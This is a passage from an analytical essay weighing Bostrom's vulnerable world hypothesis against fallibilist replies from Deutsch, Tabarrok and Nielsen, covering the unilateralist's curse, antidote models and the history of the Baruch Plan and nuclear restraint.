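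In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already contain the problem in many fields. A chemist who forwards a doubtful malaria drug does little harm, because many later stages of development can catch side effects. International negotiations make governments share their estimates before anyone acts, so Armstrong doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections. He expects the curse to matter most with rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. A black ball could involve all three. Experts have little data on rare disasters and rely heavily on theoretical models, so their estimates differ widely, and the most optimistic estimate can be further from the truth.

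### Can well-meaning people avoid the mistake?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People could share their evidence before acting, though this may be impossible if the evidence is dangerous, and they may still disagree. They could require a higher estimated benefit before acting when many others can also act. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for action is 0.54 with two actors and about 1 with four. People could also defer to a law, a chosen decision-maker or a majority vote.

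Voting makes a mistake much less likely. With the same five countries and the project worth −1, the chance of a mistake is 58% if each country acts alone and 16% if one of them decides for all. If they vote and abide by the result, it is 3%, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

Without a vote, careful reasoning helps only up to a point. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* describes researchers who must decide separately whether to publish a paper that may be dangerous. A rational researcher notices that their choice matters only if everyone else has kept quiet, perhaps because the others think the paper is harmful. But if everyone kept quiet for that reason, their silence would not be evidence about the paper. The solution is for each researcher who favours publishing to do so only some of the time. If there are fifteen researchers who each judge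 correctly 75% of the time and consider the two possible mistakes equally bad, those who favour publishing should do so about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper is then about 43%, compared with 99% if each simply acts on their own opinion. A majority vote would reduce it to below 2%.

These remedies work only on people who want to avoid harm and realise that others face the same choice, so a vote will not stop somebody who wants to destroy civilization.

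The curse also applies when any one actor can block a project. A treaty that needs every signatory's approval will fail if one of them underestimates its value, and a single permanent member can veto a resolution of the UN Security Council. So having more independent governments makes it more likely both that one will start something disastrous and that one will block a safeguard that requires unanimity.

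### What has to be true for one defector to be enough?

The argument needs five conditions: one act is enough, defence fails, deterrence fails, access is wide, and attempts are roughly independent. The table starts with a million capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, which gives a yearly risk of 63%. It then relaxes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Relaxed version | Yearly risk |
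|---|---|---|
| One act suffices | It takes five acts in the same year | 0.4% |
| Defence fails | Defences stop 99 attempts in 100 | 1% |
| Deterrence fails | Fear of punishment stops 9 attackers in 10 | 9.5% |
| Access is wide | Only 10,000 people have the capability | 1% |
| Attempts are independent | Either everyone acts or nobody does | 0.0001% |

Expected harm does not distinguish a catastrophe that takes one attack from one that takes many. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calculates the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack. By that measure, a thousand attacks that each kill eight million people are as bad as one attack that kills all eight billion. The difference matters because after the first of the thousand attacks, survivors could still try to prevent the rest. They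 would have little time in the easy nukes story, where eight billion capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, would carry out 8,000 attacks a year.

Defence has to be far better when many people can attack. Against those 8,000 yearly attempts, a defence that stopped 99% would let 80 through. If one success were fatal, keeping the yearly risk at 1% would require a defence that missed only about one attempt in 800,000. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He notes that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on its surroundings. A germ that is deadly to one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and missiles are less frightening if an effective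 shield comes first. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop. A cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth would be one, though he finds that implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines that are easy to create and hard to contain.

Deterrence works on people who expect to be punished and want to avoid it, which excludes the apocalyptic residual and any country that believes it is helping the world. States are usually easier to deter than individuals because they have territory and populations to lose. But having only a few actors doesn't guarantee safety, because each may be much more likely to act than an ordinary person. If each of nine nuclear states had a 1% chance per year of starting a catastrophic war, the combined risk would be almost 9% a year.

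Counting only governments can underestimate how many people have access to nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that during much of the Cold War, American commanders several ranks below the president may have had authority to launch them, and even more officers were physically able to. In August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

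People can also easily overestimate access if they look only at how destructive a weapon is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the growth of destructive power with rough figures for how many people one person could harm: 5 with a rock in the Stone Age, 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. But no single person could have built the 1945 bomb, which took a huge government project.

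The difficulty of making a weapon determines which actors are most dangerous. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. With many steps, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though there are far more weak actors. With fewer steps, weak actors become the more likely culprits. Suppose that a state laboratory succeeds at each step 90% of the time, an amateur succeeds 10% of the time, and a thousand amateurs try for every such laboratory. If the attack takes six steps, the laboratory is about 500 times as likely to succeed as all the amateurs combined. If it takes three, their chances are about equal. If it takes only one, about a hundred amateurs will succeed. A technology that removed a few difficult steps could therefore suddenly change who is dangerous, even if it gave states no new power.

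Techniques are often difficult at first, which leaves time to act. Bostrom suggests that in the first few years only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a biological black ball. Screening the people who work there could then reduce the risk considerably, although screening all of humanity would be hopeless.

Independence is the least realistic of the five conditions. The formula assumes that each person's chance of destroying the world is independent from year to year, but whether someone would do it probably depends largely on lasting character traits. In the extreme case, one person in a million is always willing to destroy the world and nobody else ever is. A group of 10,000 people then has a 1% chance of containing such a person. If it doesn't contain one this year, it won't next year either, unless new people join. If the whole membership changed every 30 years,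 the risk over a century would be about 4%, compared with 63% under the formula. Attempts can also encourage one another, because a spectacular attack shows everybody that such a thing can be done, and a second attacker may soon follow. This imitation matters little if one attack is enough to destroy the world, but a great deal if it would take hundreds.

### The same diversity supplies critics and defectors

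The percentages so far assume that the five countries considering the harmful project think independently. If they all relied on the same scientists and newspapers, and so all made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall from 58% to 16%. But the chance that a majority votes for the project would rise from 3% to 16%. Independent thinking therefore makes a disaster more likely if any one country can act alone, but less likely if a majority must approve the project first.

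This result is uncomfortable for a fallibilist, because a society needs people who think differently to find its mistakes, and some of those people will be badly wrong. If it trains everyone to conform so that nobody does anything rash, its votes and debates become nearly worthless as checks, because a hundred people repeating one opinion provide no more evidence than one person does. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point using Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. When forecasters who usually disagree agree on a conclusion, it deserves more confidence than any of them would give it alone.

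The post argues that conformity has done more harm than individual initiative. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But they say people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think that past societies were so deferential that some rashness brought them closer to the right balance, and that scientists today, who win prizes for being first, may need more restraint.

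The historical record cannot settle whether letting people try things is a good policy for acts that could end civilization, because every maverick in it, including the man with the rabbits, made a choice that civilization could survive. The policy may do very well on average when failures are survivable and still be a bad one for the few acts that allow no second attempt.

The comment on forecasting recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they form and argue for their own views but pool those views before doing anything important. This leaves room for critics while restraining well-meaning defectors, and is close to how parliaments and courts already work. This rule is hardest to apply when speaking is itself the dangerous act. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept the secret. Staff at an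 American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it to criticise the government. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that exposing this was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

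## How do fallibilists answer the argument?

The staff of *The Progressive* accepted a danger for the sake of public criticism. Deutsch goes further and argues that a society that slows discovery to keep itself safe is likely to make itself less safe, because new knowledge is people's main protection against disaster. His direct answer to Bostrom's urn argument rests on a general view about why things go wrong.

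### All evils come from a lack of knowledge

Deutsch calls this view optimism. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he described it to the science journalist John Horgan as the proposition that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that people can attain the missing knowledge through reason and science. He isn't forecasting that things will go well.

In *The Bright Side*, an excerpt from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that if no law of physics forbids turning a sick person into a healthy one, the only thing that can stop people from doing it is not knowing how. He concludes that a cure is possible for every disease, except brain damage that has already wiped out the patient's personality. When time and wealth are limited, he argues, either physics forbids removing an evil with the time and resources available or there is a way to do it.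 He also assumes that the limits physics imposes are not themselves evils. For example, nobody can foresee the future, but he thinks people can make progress without foreseeing it.

A germ designed to kill everyone is a physical object, so by the same reasoning there is probably some way to stop it. If it destroyed a civilization, that would be because people "did not know enough, in time".

Bostrom could accept most of this, because his argument requires only that protection could come too late. He and Deutsch disagree about how often people will protect themselves in time.

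Deutsch tells an old story about a prisoner condemned to death, who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. The prisoner tells a fellow inmate that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, he himself might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape, learn a conjuring trick, or persuade the king to repeal the law. Each of these may be unlikely, but he needs only one. If he had fifty independent chances of 5% each, he would have a 92% chance of surviving.

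Small chances add up in the prisoner's favour here, just as they made a million slightly dangerous people so deadly. But this works only because he has a year and only one king to deal with. If a thousand kings could each behead him on any day they chose, he would need to escape every sentence before any of them carried one out.

*The Beginning of Infinity* applies the principle to history. Deutsch argues that every fallen civilization could have been saved if its people had innovated faster. Those destroyed by plague, for example, lacked medicines that had always been possible. He regards the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding anything not known to be safe, as a form of pessimism. Caution guards only against the dangers people foresee. When an unforeseen one arrives, a society that has stopped innovating must face it with what it already knows.

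This is a good argument against stopping altogether, and Bostrom agrees that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe. But it is weak evidence about black balls. Even if no ancient civilization died of inventing too fast, none could have invented anything that would kill everybody. Deutsch's own claim also has an exception, and terminal errors fall under it. He writes that the harm an innovation can do is always finite, while the good may be unlimited, provided that the innovation does not destroy the growth of knowledge itself.

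Deutsch's values give him a reason to take the exception seriously. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, he told the writer Sam Harris (2016) that because any idea may need improving, protecting the means of improving knowledge is more important than any particular piece of it. Someone who believes this should be especially careful about acts that could leave nobody to improve knowledge.

Deutsch accepts some caution of this kind. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter germs to study them, sometimes making them more dangerous. Deutsch said he wouldn't want to stop something just because it might produce new knowledge, but that it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure before doing the experiments. He called this a problem of scheduling. He agreed that a pause until laboratories met some standard would be reasonable in principle, though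 he suspected that a general halt would be unnecessary and the standard badly chosen. In practice this is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, which also concerns the order of discoveries.

### Can anyone know the odds?

Deutsch also denies that anyone can say how likely a black ball is. The future of civilization depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and a person who could predict the content of a future idea would already have it. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch asks which knowledge people in 1900 would have expected to provide abundant electricity in 2000. Nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom, which scientists had hardly begun to explore.

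The cosmologist Martin Rees has estimated that civilization has no better than a fifty-fifty chance of getting through this century without a serious setback. Deutsch rejects any comparison with Russian roulette, where the player knows that the gun has six chambers and one bullet. He argues that nobody can list the possible outcomes for civilization, let alone attach a probability to each.

He thinks people can have reasonable expectations without such numbers. When President Kennedy proposed going to the moon, he said the rocket would need alloys that nobody had invented. No one could have calculated the project's chance of success until it was far along, because success depended on solving problems that no one yet knew about. People supported it because they thought it was worth doing and possible in principle.

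Asking for a probability can also distort an argument. Deutsch told the psychologist Steven Pinker that if somebody asks for your probability that AI will destroy humanity and you say zero, you imply that no evidence could ever change your mind. If you say one in a million, the questioner replies that this is far too high for the end of the human race, so you must do whatever he recommends, whatever the sacrifice. Deutsch complains that the whole exchange is about somebody's beliefs. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine.

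This objection does weaken Bostrom's calculations. His estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would achieve little assumes an even spread of probabilities, which reflects ignorance rather than any observation.

Pinker defended putting numbers on beliefs by citing Tetlock's finding that forecasters who state probabilities, and adjust them as news comes in, regularly beat newspaper pundits with big ideas. To judge the chance of a terrorist attack, for instance, these forecasters might start with the number of attacks in the past five years. But Pinker conceded that when people are spectacularly ignorant they may be picking numbers at random. Nobody has a record of predicting black balls, whereas Tetlock's forecasters answer questions that events soon settle, so they can learn from their misses.

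Even if Deutsch is right that nobody can know the odds of drawing a black ball, his objection does not support pressing ahead. Nobody could then know that a black ball is unlikely, and a government would still have to decide whether to fund a laboratory. The uranium example also applies to harms as well as benefits, since people in 1900 could not have foreseen the atomic bomb any better than the nuclear power station.

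Deutsch answers that prophecies lean towards pessimism because forecasters can see existing problems but not future solutions. This is true and explains many failed predictions of famine. But forecasters also leave out problems that nobody has thought of yet, such as mirror bacteria before anyone understood that molecules can be left- or right-handed. Deutsch can't know which omission is larger without the kind of foresight he says is impossible.

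He told Harris that it was fairly implausible that people would destroy themselves, and very implausible that civilizations in general do so. He would presumably call these judgements about explanations, not probabilities. That seems fair, but the case for the vulnerable world can take the same form. One can argue, without using probabilities, that a cheap weapon would be fatal if many people could make it, one use were enough and no defence arrived in time. A critic would have to show which part of that argument is wrong.

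### Do white balls remove black ones?

Deutsch's direct reply to Bostrom does try to show this. He told Patel that the urn is a bad picture because every white ball drawn reduces the number of black balls left inside. A general method of making vaccines, for instance, might make many deadly germs manageable before anyone had created them. The danger from each new draw would then tend to shrink as knowledge grew.

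He added that this was not a law of nature. He said the next ball could be black and could be the end of us, though he thinks all arguments that it will be are fallacious. Elsewhere in the interview he said he would never call self-destruction impossible, because people are free to make enough wrong choices to bring it about. So he and Bostrom agree that a fatal draw is possible. Bostrom's hypothesis is only that one will come eventually under present arrangements, not that it will come next.

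As evidence, Deutsch points out that people have become much safer over the history of civilization. Plagues used to kill a third or half of the people in the places they struck, and might have killed everyone. Genetic evidence suggests that humanity came close to extinction about 70,000 years ago. For most of the past two million years, an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have ended the human line, whereas he says that one heading for Earth today would just mean higher taxes.

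The remark about taxes is too confident. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres across and shifted its orbit. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would have more than 200,000 times the volume. Still, with enough warning people could at least try to deflect it, which no earlier society could have done. Deutsch is right that knowledge has greatly reduced the danger from nature.

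But asteroids don't get cheaper to aim as science advances. Patel put to Deutsch an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last only about another 700 years because destroying things costs much less than building them, and a new kind of bomb might one day cost $60,000. Deutsch replied that people could not end civilization at present even if they tried. He said an all-out nuclear war would cause vast suffering, but some people would survive and resolve never to do it again.

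If that is right, nuclear war would not be a terminal error, but it could still be a devastation as Bostrom defines the word. The survivors' resolve not to repeat the disaster would protect them only if everyone able to repeat it shared that resolve. Governments with large arsenals might share it, but in the easy nukes scenario a few individuals do not.

Discoveries can also turn harmless balls black. A tool for making vaccines quickly may help somebody make a virus, and a chemical that was safe when only a few specialists could alter it may become dangerous when anyone can. The urn gets safer only if knowledge removes dangers faster than it adds them. Deutsch's examples from nature can't show that it does, because scientific progress improves people's defences against natural plagues and asteroids without making those threats more dangerous.

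In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch accepted much of what worries Cowen. Making nuclear weapons takes a far smaller share of a country's wealth than it did in 1944, he said, and the share will keep falling. He thinks other weapons able to end civilization have not appeared partly because Enlightenment countries could retaliate with nuclear arms. This gives those countries some decades to deal with hostile states. But he said "we're doomed" unless they eventually solve the problem of spreading the Enlightenment to bad actors, which they have not yet done.

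Here Deutsch comes close to saying that the present order will end in disaster unless something about it changes. He would change people's motives, whereas Bostrom would change policing and governance. Bostrom thought that changing motives would do little against weapons that individuals can use. Deutsch is more hopeful because he thinks open societies are already extremely good at raising people who don't want to destroy them. He guesses that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

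In a population of eight billion, that guess implies 80 dangerous people, compared with 8,000 under Bostrom's figure. The reduction would help greatly if it took a thousand attackers to destroy civilization with a black ball, but if one were enough, better education would have to reach all 80.

Deutsch's doubts about moratoria lead to a similar difficulty. He told Pinker that a ban on gain-of-function research might sometimes be justified, but that not everyone would obey it, and that bad actors certainly wouldn't if breaking it gave them a military advantage. Bostrom also observes that some would defect, but he concludes that somebody must be able to enforce the ban, whereas Deutsch concludes that the better-behaved countries must stay ahead. Staying ahead might not be enough against a germ that kills its makers' friends as well as their enemies.

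### Martin Rees and the gap between knowing and doing

Deutsch and Rees debated these questions in October 2015, at an event on optimism organised by the RSA (a London society that promotes social progress), the British Museum and King's College London. BSECS's announcement, *Optimism, Knowledge and the Future of Enlightenment*, gave the subject as "the role of knowledge in making the future". According to the summary in organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch argued that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge. Rees shared his optimism about technology but was pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks.

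Rees told Philps (2019), in *Astrophysicist Martin Rees*, that he worries about the gap between the wonderful uses people could make of new technologies and what actually happens. In Mason's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he argued that the danger has grown because there are more people, who put more strain on the environment, and because they are so closely connected that trouble in one country can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. He added that technology now lets even a few people cause massive disruption through cyber or biological attacks.

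This is a better objection to Deutsch than a list of frightening inventions, because even if science can find the answers, people may not use them. Sri Lanka's government, for example, ignored the agronomists' advice before the harvest failed.

Deutsch can reply that the government lacked knowledge too. Its leaders didn't understand the farming, and Sri Lankans didn't know how to build institutions that would have made their leaders listen. That may well be true, but he can say the same after any failure. No failure can then refute his principle, which makes it much less reassuring. If "knowledge" includes knowing how to persuade every laboratory in the world to heed a warning, or how to stop one that refuses, then people don't have it yet. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if it lacks that knowledge and has a black ball in its urn.

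The two physicists also disagree about what people can understand. As Deutsch described it to Patel, Rees believes that some truths may be as far beyond human brains as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that the brain is a general-purpose computer, limited only by its speed and memory, and that people can extend both with machines. If Rees is right, some dangers might have defences that nobody could understand. Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand any defence, they might take too long to find it.

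### An antidote for every black ball

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) grants for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, and tries to show that people should still draw from it faster. He defends political liberty and rapid technological progress, which he thinks support each other, and doubts that a surveillance state would reduce the danger.

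In Tabarrok's model, the balls can change one another's colour. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or improvements to the immune system could each disarm a biological weapon. Against easy nukes, people might put up buildings that withstand explosions, or use the new energy source to power vehicles that let them live very far apart. Even inventions with no obvious connection to the danger would help by making people rich enough to pay for protection. Tabarrok assumes that for every black ball there is at least one other that makes it safe, and that a civilization which had discovered everything would be safe, so the only danger is making discoveries in the wrong order.

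He supports the assumption about antidotes with a rough count. If there is at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones, he reasons, there should be enough white balls to counter the black ones. But however many white balls there are, there may be none that counters a particular black one.

His simplest case has two balls, a black one and its antidote. If people draw neither, they stagnate until a natural disaster kills them. If they draw both, they have an even chance of getting the antidote first and surviving. If every century of human life is equally valuable and a stagnant society would last 10,000 centuries, drawing is the better bet as long as the survivors would last more than 20,000 centuries, because the chance of surviving is one half.

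The calculation is correct, but acting on it would mean risking everyone's life on a coin toss. It also considers only two options, drawing at random and never drawing again. People who could tell the balls apart even slightly would do better to look for the antidote first.

Tabarrok's more interesting claim is that people become safer if they draw several balls at once. Take ten balls, of which one is black, one is its antidote and eight make no difference. If people draw one ball a year, the antidote comes before the black ball half the time. If they draw two a year, the black ball and the antidote have a one-in-nine chance of coming out in the same year. Tabarrok counts that as safe, so the chance of survival rises to five in nine, or about 56%. If they drew all ten in one year, they would certainly survive.

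But drawing in pairs doesn't make the antidote more likely to come first. It raises the chance of survival only because a tie counts as safe. If a tie were fatal, drawing in pairs would lower the chance of survival to 44%.

A commenter on the essay objected to this step, arguing that discovering a technology is not the same as deploying it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. The commenter asked readers whether they would feel confident about next year if all eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow.

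In the ten-ball example, if people need two years to produce and distribute the antidote, and somebody uses the black ball as soon as it appears, the antidote must be drawn at least two years before the black ball. This happens 40% of the time with one draw a year, but only 27% of the time with two. If attackers are instead slow enough that an antidote discovered up to two years after the black ball still arrives in time, drawing faster helps a great deal.

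| When the antidote must be discovered | Survival with one draw a year | Survival with two draws a year |
|---|---|---|
| In the same year as the black ball, or earlier | 50% | 56% |
| At least two years before it | 40% | 27% |
| No more than two years after it | 69% | 87% |

The effect of faster discovery on people's safety therefore depends on whether defenders can deploy an antidote more quickly than attackers can use the weapon. Tabarrok says that faster progress shortens the dangerous period between a black ball and its antidote, and he is right about the last row of the table. His example is a technology that lets small groups alter a planet's atmosphere, which would be less threatening once people lived on many planets. But settling many planets would presumably take much longer than discovering how to do it, and if attackers needed less time than the settlers, the example would belong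 in the middle row.

Progress might also speed up deployment. If doubling the pace of discovery also halved the two-year delay, survival with two draws a year would be 44% instead of 27%, slightly better than the 40% for slow progress. So a society following Tabarrok's advice would need to speed up manufacturing and distribution as well as research.

The commenter argued that defence is likely to be slow because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may have to keep their protection working everywhere and all the time. But far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, so the defenders should have much more money and talent. Defence also doesn't always have to reach everyone. Vaccinating most people can stop a contagious disease from spreading, which protects unvaccinated people too. With easy nukes, however, every city without blast-resistant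 buildings remains a target, and rebuilding the world's cities would take decades.

Tabarrok replied that relative cost is what matters. If a virus costs the attacker $5 per infection, an antidote might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He suggested defining an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball even if both appear at once. A tie is then safe by definition, but it is much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote, because a vaccine that works perfectly but takes a year to distribute no longer counts as one.

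He makes a stronger case when he warns that trying to choose the order of discovery may backfire. A regulator who can't tell precisely which technologies are dangerous will block several at once, and these may include some that would protect us. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, he argues, would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from making cheaper reactor fuel, but would have much less effect on North Korea. He would therefore leave the choices to individual researchers and donors, whose mistakes are smaller and easier for others to offset. This works for ordinary mistakes, but with a black ball, the most mistaken researcher among thousands decides the outcome for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

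### The friendly world hypothesis

An urn in which every danger has a timely antidote would be fairly benign. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls this possibility the "friendly world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition.

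Nielsen regards his hypothesis and Bostrom's as ends of a range, and he deliberately did not make them exact opposites. Both could be false, for instance if there were a one-in-three chance that people would someday discover something fatal. Strictly read, both could also be true. Nielsen refers to the extinction of civilization and Bostrom to its devastation, so a world that repeatedly suffered terrible disasters but always recovered would fit both. Deutsch describes a nuclear war that causes vast suffering but leaves the survivors wiser, and a world where that happened would be friendly in Nielsen's sense.

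For most of his life Nielsen assumed a friendly world. He believed people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol. He now doubts that this principle can hold forever, and thinks that depends on whether cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" are possible. Some people feel sure that they are and others that they aren't. A third group he has met refuse to discuss the question, and he points out that they are in effect assuming a friendly world without having to argue for it.

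Experience is a poor guide here. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. His knowledge of explosives was correct, but the bomb depended on physics that ordinary explosives don't involve.

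Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each coated with a thin layer of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. If it holds up, the inhabitants would live in a vulnerable world with no reason to suspect it, protected mainly by their ignorance.

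Deutsch's principle holds on this planet. A fireproof shelter is possible there, and the inhabitants would die only because they hadn't built one in time. But learning more chemistry puts them in danger, and learning it faster would help only if they understood the threat before somebody made the spark.

One might reply that if such a recipe existed on Earth, natural processes would have carried it out by chance in the past few billion years. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable for simple accidents but not for things that people design. Water molecules, for example, can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones, if there are any.

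No ordinary experiment can decide between the two hypotheses. However many white balls people draw, the next might be black. A cheap device that wiped everyone out would be strong evidence against a friendly world, but nobody would survive to observe it, and it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Looking for recipes for such devices to settle the question would be reckless, because once one is found, little more is needed to use it. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is tempted to look, but he thinks scientists should resist.

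This is awkward for fallibilists, who normally want people to test their ideas as severely as possible. They can still criticise explanations, which Deutsch considers the heart of science anyway. They can ask whether a particular weapon needs a scarce material, how many difficult steps it involves, and whether a defence would work against every version of it or only the existing one. For example, the scarcity of plutonium is a good reason to think that nuclear weapons are not a recipe for ruin. The energy, by contrast, is cheap. Nielsen calculates that the amount released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

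The answers can also change with a technology's surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with a fire brigade. What people build can therefore make their world friendlier or more vulnerable, which supports Deutsch and Tabarrok to some extent. But somebody has to build the protection, and Nielsen notes that markets supply too little of it because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay.

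Some of the fallibilists' replies answer Nielsen's question much better than others. The world could be vulnerable even if all evils come from ignorance, or if nobody can know the odds. Tabarrok's model assumes the decisive point, that every danger has an antidote which will usually be ready in time. When Deutsch says the Enlightenment must spread or we're doomed, he accepts a version of Bostrom's diagnosis but proposes a different solution. Only Deutsch's claim that each discovery leaves fewer black balls in the urn denies that the world is vulnerable. To support it, he would need to show that defences have kept up with attacks by people, as opposed to natural threats.

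## Does the record show that fatal defection is likely?

For about eighty years, rival states have been able to destroy one another's cities with nuclear weapons. This is the longest test so far of whether restraint and defence can keep up with the weapons people make. When it began, many well-informed people predicted that separate states could not survive long with nuclear weapons.

### The one-world argument

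In *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), written within days of the destruction of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell called it a scientific triumph combined with a political and moral failure. His editors note in *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47* that he was already arguing for forcing the world into a single government and predicting that the United States would not share its atomic secrets with an international body.

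Russell did not trust written promises, so in *The international situation* (1945), a speech in Parliament, he proposed a strong international body that alone would hold atomic energy. In a fuller version of his argument, reported in The Spectator (1947), he thought inspectors might well stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but that once a war began, only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them. On this argument, two governments at war would each build the bomb for fear that the other was building it, even if neither was mad or wicked.

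Russell was willing to run a great risk to get such a government. Perkins (1994) distinguishes the view that the West should attack the Soviet Union outright from the view that it should attack only if the Soviets refused international control, and finds that Russell held the second. Albert Einstein also expected the change to be dangerous. In a passage from *The Atlantic* reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he said world government was certain to come and the only question was how much harm it would involve. He opposed letting any member leave, and accepted that this might lead to civil war.

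They were less clear about how bad an atomic war would be. In *The Atlantic* in 1945, Einstein guessed that it might kill two-thirds of humanity but leave enough thinking people and enough books to start again. Press accounts of Russell's views in December 1947 disagree. The Spectator reported him as saying that a few people in Patagonia and the Arctic might survive the end of civilization. NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War* reported him as saying that all human, animal and vegetable life would probably end. Einstein's war would far exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold for devastation, but only the war in the NZPA report would certainly be a terminal error.

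### The Baruch Plan

The American government took up part of this argument. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an official study, proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report aimed to make atomic development a shared enterprise and did not propose outlawing atomic weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

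Baruch wanted an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, to run every plant that could make bomb material, and to license harmless uses such as medical tracers. This would have made cheating easier to spot, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would not have had to argue about what it was for. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so punishment had to be fast and certain, with no great power able to veto it.

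The plan contained some good fallibilist ideas. The Authority would have kept reviewing the line between dangerous and harmless work as knowledge changed, and would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. But it would have had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought the Authority could recognise misuse only if it knew more than anyone else. Nobody outside the Authority would then have known enough to point out that it had drawn the line in the wrong place.

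The plan failed partly over who should take the first risk. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States stayed armed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning bombs and destroying the existing ones first, and setting up controls later. The United States would not accept that because, as Baruch said in his speech, a country "must have more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon.

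Voting was the other obstacle, because the Authority would decide by majority and would not answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the United States clearly had the majority. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July.

Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, but the documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

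### What eighty-one years without a nuclear attack rule out

According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), many people feared early in the nuclear age that without a ban or international control the world would quickly fall into nuclear war. The world adopted neither, and no nuclear war followed. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) counts eight more states that have built the bomb since the United States did. These states have gone through many crises, and some have fought wars, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

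To see how much this proves, suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world has been the same every year.

| Yearly chance of a nuclear attack | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
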